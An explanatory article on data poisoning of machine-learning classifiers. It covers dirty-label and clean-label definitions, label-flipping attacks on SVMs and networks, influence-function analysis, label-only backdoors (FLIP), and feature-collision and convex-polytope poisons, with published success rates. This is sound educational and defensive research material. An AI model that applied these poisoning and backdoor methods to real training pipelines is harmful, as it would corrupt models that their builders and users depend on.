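# Data poisoning with false and with correct labels: how a few inserted training examples change a model's decisions

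## What is data poisoning, and what makes it dirty-label or clean-label?

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker inserts examples into the training set or alters examples already there, and ordinary training on this data corrupts the model without the attacker modifying it directly. An example inserted or altered for this purpose is called a poisoned example, or poison.

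The attack is possible because the people who build models rarely make all their own data. They scrape it from the web, buy it, or collect it from users. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker could leave an image online and wait for a scraping program to pick it up, or get into a spam filter's training data by e-mailing people inside the organisation. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites earlier work which found that anyone who bought up the expired web domains in the index of an image collection such as LAION-400M could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 of 400 million images.

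Research on the subject began in computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov poisoned support vector machines, a classic kind of classifier. The first backdoors in image networks date from 2017, and Shafahi and colleagues named the clean-label attack in 2018.

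### A line on a sheet of paper

Suppose a program reduces every photograph of an American road sign to two numbers, the sign's redness and its ratio of height to width. Each photograph can then be plotted as a dot. Stop signs, which are red and as tall as they are wide, cluster in one corner of the plot, and speed-limit signs, which are white and taller than they are wide, cluster in the opposite corner. A classifier is a rule that assigns a class to any dot, and the simplest is a straight line with "stop" on one side and "speed limit" on the other. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the assigned class changes. A dot's distance from the line is its margin, though researchers also use "margin" to mean how far the top class's score exceeds the others.

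Training is the search for a good line. The learner starts from labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input and its class, and from a loss function, which measures how badly the current rule handles a given pair. In logistic regression, a standard method that turns a score into a probability, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the signed margin: the size of the score, with a plus sign if the example lies on the correct side of the line and a minus sign if it lies on the wrong side. An example exactly on the line costs 0.69. One well inside its own territory, at m = 3, costs 0.05, and one equally deep in enemy territory, at m = −3, costs 3.05. Training means choosing the parameters θ (in the picture, the slope and position of the line) that make the average loss over the training set D as small as possible:

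L(θ; D) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), with the sum running over all n examples in D.

A planted example enters this average on the same terms as an honest one, with a weight of 1/n.

Neural networks work the same way but have far more parameters. Layer by layer, a network turns its input into a point in what researchers call feature space, and its last layer draws a flat boundary there. The corresponding boundary between the original inputs can be curved and folded. Networks learn their parameters by gradient descent, in which the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts them slightly, and repeats. Developers may train all layers from random starting values (training from scratch), or they may adapt a network that somebody else has trained to a new task (fine-tuning), sometimes freezing every layer but the last. Freezing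 matters for poisoning because it gives the attacker a feature space that stays fixed during training.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three goals.

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. On the sheet of paper, the poisoned examples rotate the line until many unaltered stop signs fall on the wrong side. The natural measure is the drop in clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs the attacker has not altered.

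A targeted attack makes the model err on one or a few chosen, unaltered inputs. The model's decision boundary stays roughly where it was, except near the target, such as one particular stop sign. Since a single run either works or fails, researchers repeat the experiment and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model makes the error the attacker chose. Shafahi and colleagues ran one of their experiments 1,099 times, each with a different target image. They also tracked clean accuracy, because people may investigate a model that has visibly got worse.

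A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger, such as a small sticker on a sign, is present. Its success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce that output. The attacker also wants clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, to stay the same.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they know something in between. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. This can be realistic, since many builders start from the same few public networks. An attacker without such access can train a stand-in model and design the poisons against it,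 though they may not work on the real one. White-box experiments are often unrealistic, but they come closest to showing the worst case, which a defender needs to know.

### Two nested problems

Write D for the clean data, P for the poisons, and A for the attacker's score. The attack then consists of one optimisation inside another:

Learner: θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

Attacker: choose P from the permitted set so as to maximise A(θ(P)).

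The learner trains on clean data plus poisons, unaware of the attack. The attacker's score, A, is computed from the trained model. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's loss on clean examples. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues add two losses that the attacker wants to keep small. The loss on the target falls as the model adopts the wrong answer, and the loss on ordinary examples stays low if the model remains accurate on them. A backdoor attack uses the same sum with triggered inputs in place of the target. The permitted set defines what the attacker may do, such as how many poisons he may add, how far he may move each input, and whether he may change labels.

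This problem is hard because P affects the score only through training. To find out what one candidate set of poisons would do, the attacker must in principle train a model on it. With 100 training examples, there are about 3.9 million ways to pick four labels to flip and about 1.2 billion ways to pick six. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the poisons, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem and gave it to a commercial solver. On a toy dataset of 100 points with a linear model, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best label-flipping attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. The proof holds only for one set of starting parameters and one ordering of the data.

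Finding a provably optimal poisoning attack is hard even for logistic regression, where the usual penalty on large parameters gives the learner's problem exactly one solution. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, used this property to replace the learner's problem with an equation stating that the gradient is zero at the solution. They ran four exact methods on eight datasets at four poisoning budgets, and none of the 128 hour-long runs proved an attack optimal. Even with their better formulation, the proven upper bound on the damage was between 4% and 78% above the best attack found.

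Finding a good attack takes much less computation than finding a provably best one. The same researchers' approximate search took under a second on seven of the eight datasets. With five poisons for every 100 clean examples, it cut accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset but only 1.4 points on a breast-cancer dataset. Quadrupling the poisons on the spam data increased the drop only to about 27 points, while the loss that the attack was maximising rose from about 908 to 998, so the extent of the damage depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by loss. Because nearly all published attacks are approximate, their success rates are lower bounds, and a better attack might succeed where they failed.

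The nested form also shows how poisoning differs from the better-known adversarial example, or evasion attack. Evasion changes the input x at test time without changing θ, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph so that a trained model misclassifies it. Poisoning changes θ, and in an indiscriminate or targeted attack the test input stays as it was. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's e-mails. The retailer cannot edit those e-mails, so it cannot use evasion, but it can send messages that end up in the filter's training data. In a backdoor attack, someone must also add the trigger to the test input.

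### Is the label true, and who wrote it?

In a dirty-label attack, the poisons have labels that are false for their content, such as a photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every poison has the label that a careful annotator would give it, so someone inspecting the data won't find a mismatch between label and content. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives a dirty-label example that a reviewer would find suspicious at once, a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

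"Clean-label" has had two meanings since Shafahi and colleagues introduced the term. They used it for attacks that "do not require control over the labeling function", which is a limit on the attacker, and added that the poisons look correctly labelled to an expert, which is a property of the examples. Vassilev and colleagues use the first meaning, which they call "label limit" and list among the attacker's capabilities. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (2021), a learning theory paper, uses the second and requires the attacker's examples to agree with the true labelling function.

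When an attacker can't control the labels, the poisoned examples usually have true ones, because an honest and competent annotator labels them correctly. An attacker with full control over the labels may also choose true ones to pass inspection. But poisoned examples can get false labels even when the attacker has no control over them. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware detectors whose builders collect files from the public and label them with antivirus signatures. If an attacker submits a malicious file that the signatures miss, the training set gains a piece of malware labeled "harmless". Judged by its content, this file is a dirty-label poison, even though the attacker didn't set the label.

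Some papers also call an attack clean-label whenever the attacker keeps the original label. Cinà and colleagues use this definition in their formula, where y is the example's label before the attack and y′ is its label afterwards. The attack is clean-label if y′ = y and dirty-label if y′ ≠ y. In the accompanying text, they also require the alteration to be slight enough to preserve the input's meaning. This condition is essential because a larger alteration can make the original label false, as when a stop sign is covered in so much paint that it is no longer a stop sign.

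Surveys are hard to compare because they can classify the same attack differently. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, lists the 2012 attack on support vector machines as clean-label, while Cinà and colleagues say it manipulates both inputs and labels. Qiu puts the paper that coined "clean-label" under "watermarking" instead. Qiu also classifies as label flipping an attack on a spam filter in which the poisons were attack e-mails labeled "spam" and padded with innocent words. Most annotators would call those e-mails spam, so the labels were correct. It is safer to ignore the category names and check whether each poison's label fits its content.

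*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the label, the input, or both. The last group includes wholly fabricated examples. An attacker could also alter neither.

| What the attacker alters | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | An ordinary stop sign with the label "speed limit" | Dirty-label |
| Input only | A stop sign under faint noise, with the label "stop" | Clean-label, while people still see a stop sign |
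| Both | A stop sign with a sticker on it and the label "speed limit" | Dirty-label |
| Neither | Genuine stop signs, all from foggy days, with the label "stop" | Clean-label |

In the last row, the attacker only selects examples. Every example is real and correctly labeled, but the collection as a whole misrepresents the world. Qiu describes a more extreme attack that changes only the order in which the learner sees the examples, and that lowered test accuracy by as much as 64%. It is a borderline case of data poisoning because the attacker needs some control over the training process itself.

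### Where the definition strains

Qiu shows a handwritten zero after 120, 1,200 and 12,000 rounds of alteration. After 12,000 rounds the noise is obvious, but people still read a zero, so the image is a clean-label example despite the visible tampering. If the attacker continued until half the annotators said "zero" and half said "six", the definition would not clearly settle whether the label was correct, and probably should not. A sensible test is to show the image to several people and report how many chose the label it carries. Researchers more often limit how much each pixel may change, which is easier to check but only approximates what people see.

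Synthetic poisons are even harder to classify as dirty-label or clean-label. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues fix the poisons' labels in advance, half for each class, and let the attacker choose any inputs within the range of the data. They note that some of these points may be physically impossible. A poison in the breast-cancer dataset could combine cell measurements that no tissue has ever shown. The label "malignant" would be neither true nor false for it, because there is no tissue for the label to describe, and a careful annotator would decline to label it. Such a poison is neither dirty-label nor clean-label and belongs in a separate category. Learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that a target function assigns a label to every possible point, whether or not the point makes sense, as in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*.

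### Three ways to count poisons

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 50 of the images are poisons, all labelled "frog". The poison count is 50. The poisoning rate ε, the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, is 50/50,000, or 0.1%. The within-class rate, the share of the examples labelled "frog" that is poisoned, is 50/5,000, or 1%.

The three numbers can change independently. If the builders add 4.95 million images of other things, the count stays at 50 and the within-class rate at 1%, while ε falls to 0.001%. If "frog" is instead a rare class with only 500 images in a training set of 50,000, ε is still 0.1%, but the within-class rate rises to 10%. For dirty-label attacks, the within-class rate is also ambiguous unless the class is named, because 50 toad images labeled "frog" belong to the frog class by label and the toad class by content.

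Papers also differ on the denominator. Costa and colleagues count poisons relative to the clean data, so their budget of 20% means 20 poisons for every 100 clean examples, or ε = 16.7%. The difference is negligible at small rates. An attacker who can only alter existing frog images and must keep their labels cannot exceed ε = 10% in the balanced dataset, because the within-class rate has then reached 100%.

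## How do false labels move a decision boundary?

A false label adds a large loss at a point where the clean model gave the right answer, and training shrinks that loss by moving the boundary. How far the boundary moves depends on how many false labels the attacker adds and where.

### Five points on a line

Suppose fifty training points sit at x = −1 with the label −1, and fifty sit at x = +1 with the label +1. Least squares gives each point a score wx + b and picks the w and b that minimise the sum of squared differences between scores and labels. On this clean data, w = 1 and b = 0 fit every point exactly, so the boundary, where the score is zero, lies at x = 0.

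An attacker now adds k points at position p, all with the label −1. As long as k(p − 1) stays below 100, the new boundary lies at

k(p + 1) / (100 − k(p − 1)).

| Poison count | Position | Poisoning rate ε | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x = 1 | 4.8% | 0.10 |
| 5 | x = 5 | 4.8% | 0.38 |
| 5 | x = 10 | 4.8% | 1.00 |
| 1 | x = 50 | 1.0% | 1.00 |

In the last two rows the whole positive class sits on the boundary. If the attacker moves the poisons out any further, the model misclassifies all fifty positive points and clean accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

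Distance matters this much because the loss squares each error. At x = 1, the clean line gives a score of 1 and the poison's label is −1, so the error is 2 and the squared error is 4. At x = 10, the error is 11 and the squared error is 121. With five errors of that size, the line that minimizes the total loss is much flatter, with a slope of 0.09 instead of 1.

Setting the boundary to 1 in the formula gives k × p = 50, so an attacker can use fewer poisons by making each one proportionally more extreme. Fifty poisons at x = 1, five at x = 10 and one at x = 50 all move the boundary to 1, at poisoning rates of 33%, 4.8% and 1.0%. A poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how extreme the poisons may be.

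Distance alone causes some of the damage. Five points at x = 10 with the true label, +1, would still move the boundary to 0.29, because squared loss also penalises scores that are too far on the correct side.

Bounding the inputs makes this attack much weaker. If the builders clip every input to the range from −1 to 1, the attacker's best choice is x = 1, and he needs fifty poisons, a third of the training set. The limit is looser for real inputs because they have many dimensions. An image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, can be 28 units away from an all-black image.

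Switching to logistic loss helps only a little. With logistic regression and no penalty on large parameters, five poisons at x = 10 move the boundary to 0.80 instead of 1.00, but placing them at about x = 10.9 moves it to 1.00 again. The logistic loss limits how strongly a point can pull on its own score, but the point's pull on the slope is that limited amount multiplied by x, so it still grows with distance. A loss that levels off for very large errors would limit the poisons' effect more, but the training problem would be harder and have several possible solutions.

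### The first-order shift

The same reasoning gives a general formula for small amounts of poison. Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average clean loss L. Mixing in poison at rate ε changes the training loss to (1 − ε)L + εLₚ, where Lₚ is the average loss on the poisons. At the old solution the clean gradient is zero, so the only force on the parameters is εg, where g is the gradient of Lₚ there. As the parameters move by some amount Δ, the clean data push back with a force of about HΔ. The two balance when HΔ + εg = 0, which gives

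Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g.

Statisticians call −H⁻¹g the influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

The vector g gives the direction and strength of the poison's pull. In logistic regression, the strength is the size of the input multiplied by the probability the model gives to the opposite of the example's label. For an example well on the correct side of the boundary, at a signed margin of m = 3, that probability is 0.05. If an attacker flips the label, it becomes 0.95, so the example pulls twenty times as strongly and in the wrong direction. This is the main reason false labels are such efficient poisons.

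The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the clean loss, which measure its curvature. The same pull from a poisoned example moves the parameters farther in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply, and multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this. Multiplying the resulting shift Δ by the gradient of the loss on a particular test input, the target, estimates the poison's effect on that input. A poison that moves only parameters the target does not depend on has no effect on it.

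In the example on the line, with five poisons at x = 1, the formula predicts a slope of 0.905 and an intercept of −0.095. The true values are 0.909 and −0.091.

### Where the formula fails

With the five poisons at x = 10, the formula predicts a slope of −4.24, while the true slope is 0.09. The prediction is wrong because H includes only the curvature of the clean loss. Distant poisons add a lot of curvature, which limits how far the slope moves.

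By contrast, the formula underestimates a poison's effect when it starts from the poisoned model and estimates what removing the poison would do. H then includes the poison's own curvature, so the formula uses more curvature than the model will have after the removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found such underestimates on five datasets of images, text and sound, using logistic regression where the number of parameters was close to the number of examples or a sizeable fraction of it. Their correction divides each estimate by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature that comes from the example itself. For the single poison at x = 50, h is 0.96, so the uncorrected formula gives only one twenty-sixth of the poison's effect. They also added a car image with the label "truck" to a training set, and the uncorrected formula again underestimated the effect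 of removing it.

Deep networks are a more serious problem, because the derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network that met neither condition. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training from the existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) later found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones.

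Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, removed randomly chosen examples from the training data of five networks. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they continued training from the existing parameters. Koh and Liang's better result may be partly due to their choice of examples, since large effects are easier to distinguish from the noise of retraining.

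Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three causes. First, a network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch can lead to a different one. Second, developers usually stop training early, so retraining also shows the effect of training for longer. Third, to make H invertible, researchers add a damping term that holds the parameters near their old values. The formula did predict how the network would change if researchers dropped the example while keeping the network's other predictions close to what they were, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. For poisoning, though, retraining from scratch is often the comparison that matters, because the victim trains on the poisoned data from the start. Bae and colleagues also found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples, which makes it less reliable for predicting the joint effect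 of many poisons.

Controlling the randomness in training makes the test fairer. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes retraining from a saved state with the data in the same order, so that only the data weights differ, and reports that the validity of the predictions depends on the training recipe. An attacker rarely has that much control. Working with language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all sentences with a given grammatical feature or fact and retrained to confirm that the model had learned it from them. The examples that influence scores then identified were relevant on average, but often did not contain the feature or fact. The formula is therefore dependable for simple models and small doses. For deep networks, it can help find promising poisons, but the attacker must test them by training.

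### One altered digit

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this kind of calculation to design poisons in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), five years before Koh and Liang's paper. Koh and Liang note that their own method of altering training images is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 method.

A support vector machine is trained to find the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero for every example with a signed margin m of at least 1, so examples on the correct side and well beyond the gap don't affect the solution. Only examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary determine where the boundary lies.

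In Biggio and colleagues' attack, the attacker copies a training example, flips the copy's label, and adds it to the training data. After training the machine, the attacker calculates how the loss on a separate validation set would change if the added example moved slightly in each direction. The attacker then moves the example a small step in the direction that increases this loss most, retrains, and repeats until the increase becomes negligible. The steps must be small because the formula for this calculation is exact only while no training example changes its role, for instance from helping to determine the boundary to having no effect on it.

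On artificial two-dimensional data with a straight boundary, the poison moved to the corner of the box that the researchers had drawn around it. Without the box it would have kept moving, as on the line. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows a curved boundary and makes an example's effect fade with distance, the poison stopped at a point inside the area they examined.

They then tried pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images per experiment. Adding one poisoned image (ε of about 1%) raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the image's label caused only part of this increase, and changing its pixels caused the rest. The pixel changes also made the label less false, as a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. This may help explain why surveys disagree about whether the attack is dirty-label.

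*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports the same experiment and says that the one-poison result is the best of five attempts from different starting points. With a single attempt per poison, the attacker had to poison 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error. An attacker who knows the training data can make as many attempts as he likes in private, so it is fair to count the best one. But Biggio and colleagues assumed that he knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and that he controls the poison's label. The training set was also tiny, at 100 images.

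### Random flips and chosen flips

An attacker who can't alter inputs may still be able to change labels, for instance as a paid annotator or a user who marks e-mails as spam. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites work from 2011 that poisoned support vector machines with both random and deliberately chosen label flips.

Random flips tend to do less damage than the same number of flips in one class, because flips in opposite classes offset each other. If we flip 26 labels among the hundred clean points, 13 from each class, the fitted line gets flatter but the boundary stays at 0, and the model still classifies every point correctly. If all 26 come from the positive class, most labels at x = +1 become negative, the boundary moves past that point, and the model misclassifies half the clean data.

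In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) compared chosen label flips with random ones on five real datasets, using 500 training examples from each. They searched for the worst set of flips with four approximate methods. One of these favours examples that the model classifies with confidence, and picks them from opposite sides of the two classes so that the flips all tilt the boundary the same way. With 20% of the labels flipped, the chosen flips brought the error close to 50%, no better than tossing a coin, while random flips barely brought it to 30%. On an artificial dataset with a curved boundary, flipping a chosen 10% of the labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. These are worst cases, since the attacker knew both the model and all the training data.

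Flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary worked rather well against straight boundaries but poorly against curved ones, which respond mostly to nearby points. Researchers had earlier recommended, on theoretical grounds, protecting against poisoning with kernels that limit each example's effect. Xiao and colleagues found that these kernels did not help against label flips, and that a flexible boundary could even be easier to distort. Such kernels limit how extreme an input can be, but an attacker who flips labels does not need extreme inputs.

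Chosen label flips can also do more harm than random ones in neural networks. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025), an attacker flips new labels in every round of training, choosing those that most obstruct the correct update. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, collections of handwritten digits and small photographs respectively, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones, including in a two-layer network. For a fixed number of flips, an attacker with access to more of the data often did more harm because he had more candidates to choose from. However, this attacker watches training as it happens, which someone who poisons a dataset in advance cannot do.

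The effect of false labels also depends on the type of model. Even random noise can harm support vector machines. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that their hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise. When *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared models with 5% to 20% of labels flipped, the linear models were harmed most, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. Large neural networks can memorise false labels. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks reached zero training error on completely random labels. A network that flexible can fit a false label by bending the boundary around one example and leaving the rest almost unchanged.

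Bending the boundary locally is of little use in an indiscriminate attack, but it suits a targeted one. For models in which each label flip narrows the gap between two classes by a known amount, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows how to find the smallest number of flips that changes a given prediction. The method ranks the flips by how much they narrow the gap, then adds them up, largest first, until the gap closes. Flips aimed at a rare class can also go unnoticed. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), 48 flipped labels made a model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars without changing its overall accuracy.

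### Backdoors from labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that an attacker can plant a backdoor using only false labels. Attackers usually teach a model to respond to a trigger by putting the trigger into training images. In their attack, FLIP, every training image stays clean, and the trigger first appears in the model's inputs after training.

The attacker first trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, in which trucks with the trigger carry the label "deer", and saves their parameters during training. Starting from a saved set of parameters, he compares a training step on the expert's own batch of images with a step on the same batch in which clean images replace the triggered ones. He adjusts the labels in the clean batch so that both steps lead to nearly the same parameters, minimising the squared distance between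 the two results divided by the squared length of the expert's step. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. To turn them into ordinary labels, he flips the labels of only those examples whose mixture most strongly favours a wrong class.

The method works because an example affects training only through its gradient, g in the first-order formula. If a batch of clean images with some false labels has nearly the same gradient as a batch with truck images containing the trigger, training moves towards the same backdoored model.

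Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32 network. The table shows the share of truck test images containing the trigger that the model classified as deer.

| Trigger | 150 flips (0.3%) | 300 (0.6%) | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Small patch in each corner | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
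| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern and 1,000 flips, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Two simpler methods, relabelling random trucks as deer and relabelling the trucks that most resembled the trigger, needed about ten times as many flips. The attacker does not need to know the exact network. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for ResNet-32 succeeded 98% of the time on the larger ResNet-18, but they succeeded only 40% of the time when the victim fine-tuned the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer.

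Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips. They confirmed the result for the wave pattern, at 99.7%, but got only 32.4% for the patch, in a single run. Their patch changes nine pixels, the size of one corner patch, whereas Jha and colleagues put a patch in all four corners, which may explain the lower figure. They also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on images of trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer", although the method requires neither. Most of the poisons were therefore ordinary trucks labeled "deer", which matters for anyone auditing the labels.

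The attack is stronger when the attacker can supply mixed labels directly, as in knowledge distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on clean images using a "teacher" model's predictions as labels. Developers had regarded distillation as a defence, and it does work against an ordinary backdoor. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, the trigger worked on the teacher 99.9% of the time and on the student 0.2% of the time. When they used FLIP's mixed labels instead, the student learned the backdoor.

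## How can correctly labelled examples cause a chosen error?

Correctly labelled training examples can still cause errors. In the least-squares example from the preceding section, five correctly labelled points at x = 10 moved the boundary from 0 to about 0.29, because the squared loss also penalises scores that are too far on the correct side. As a result, a positive example at x = 0.2, which the model classified correctly without those five points, now falls on the negative side.

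This trick is nearly useless against neural networks that classify images, because they usually train with cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss. An example at a signed margin of 10 has a loss of only 0.00005, so it barely changes the parameters. To change a network using true labels, the attacker needs examples whose loss is still large, which are inputs that people classify correctly and the network gets wrong. Evasion attackers make such inputs to fool a trained model. A clean-label attacker adds them to the training data, where the parameter changes that correct the network's mistakes on them also cause the error the attacker wants.

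### Feature collision

Feature collision is the attack for which Shafahi and colleagues coined the term "clean-label". The attacker picks a target t, an unaltered image that he wants the model to get wrong, such as an aeroplane that it should call a frog. He also picks a base image b, which is a genuine frog. He then searches for a poison x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the image's position in feature space, just before the network's last layer. The first term is small when the network represents the poison almost as it represents the aeroplane. The second is small when the poison's pixels are close to the frog's, and β sets how much this matters. The search alternates between a step that moves the features towards the aeroplane and a step that pulls the pixels back towards the frog. Both terms can be small at once because a network's features depend on the pixels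 in such a complicated way that small, well-chosen pixel changes can move an image a long way in feature space.

An annotator sees a frog in the poison image and labels it "frog". In feature space, though, the image sits among the aeroplanes, so for the last layer the label is effectively false. Retraining lowers the resulting loss by rotating the boundary until the poison is on the frog side. The target is not in the training set, so misclassifying it does not add to the loss. If the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary, it ends up on the frog side too.

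Shafahi and colleagues first attacked InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, with all its layers frozen except the last. They retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each and a single poison (ε of about 0.06%). The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets, whereas Koh and Liang had reached a 57% success rate on the same task by using influence functions to alter training images. Shafahi and colleagues' poison lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. It also rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees, mostly during the first pass through the data.

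This set-up suited the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training examples to fit, so it could fit every example, however odd. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning, where a developer reuses a pretrained network for a new task.

### When every layer can change

The single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues let training change all the layers. They tested this on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, which they had already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training changed the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of the frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were. The last layer's boundary barely moved. The collision had depended on a flaw in how the early layers processed images, which retraining corrected.

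To keep the network from separating the poisons from the target, the researchers blended a copy of the target into 50 different base images at 30% opacity, making 50 poisons. Separating the target from all 50 is much harder than separating it from one. The attack made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The last layer's boundary moved by only a fraction of a degree. Instead, the early layers changed and moved the target's features to the dogs' side of the boundary.

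The success rate also depended on the target. With 50 poisoned frog images, the attack succeeded 53% of the time against randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the time against the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified with the least confidence.

The faint copy of the target makes it debatable whether the poison has a clean label. On images as small as CIFAR-10's, people often miss a copy at 30% opacity but notice one at 50%. The poison is also partly a picture of the target, so some of the attack's strength comes from including the same image that a dirty-label attacker would have added openly.

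### Surrounding the target

Another weakness of feature collision is that the attacker must know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same images represent them differently in feature space, so a poison whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in the other. An attacker can try to force a collision in many stand-in networks at once, but this imposes so many constraints that visible traces of the target appear in the poison. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows poisoned pictures of hooks in which one can make out a fish.

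The convex polytope attack by Zhu and colleagues places several poisons around the target instead of one on top of it. If a linear classifier puts the points 2 and 4 on a line in the same class, it must also put 3 there. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because a linear classifier assigns an input to the class with the highest score, and the boundary between any two classes is flat. If the region for a class contains a set of points, it therefore also contains all their weighted averages. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class also puts the target there if and only if the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

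The attacker therefore adjusts k poisons and their weights c₁, …, cₖ to minimise

‖f(t) − Σ cⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²,

summed over a set of stand-in networks, while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Each network can have its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the enclosed region in each of them.

In the experiments, the attacker used five poisoned ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500 images (ε = 1%) to try to make a network classify a chosen frog as a ship. The victim's network was never one of the attacker's stand-in networks, though it often had the same architecture as one of them. When only the last layer was trainable, feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while convex polytope succeeded nearly half the time or more on most networks. When all layers were trainable, convex polytope almost always failed, because fine-tuning changed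 the features and the poisons no longer surrounded the target. Designing the poisons to surround the target at several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% for architectures that were among the attacker's stand-ins.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the convex polytope loss stops falling once the target is inside the enclosed region. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge, where a slight difference between networks can push it out. They instead fixed every weight at 1/k, so that the loss keeps falling until the target reaches the centre. With all layers trainable, this raised the success rate by 18 percentage points on average, and by 27 points when they also averaged over random variations of the stand-in networks. It was also much faster, because searching for the weights had taken most of the time. Making one set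 of poisons took 15 minutes, or 98 with the averaging, compared with 1,180 for convex polytope.

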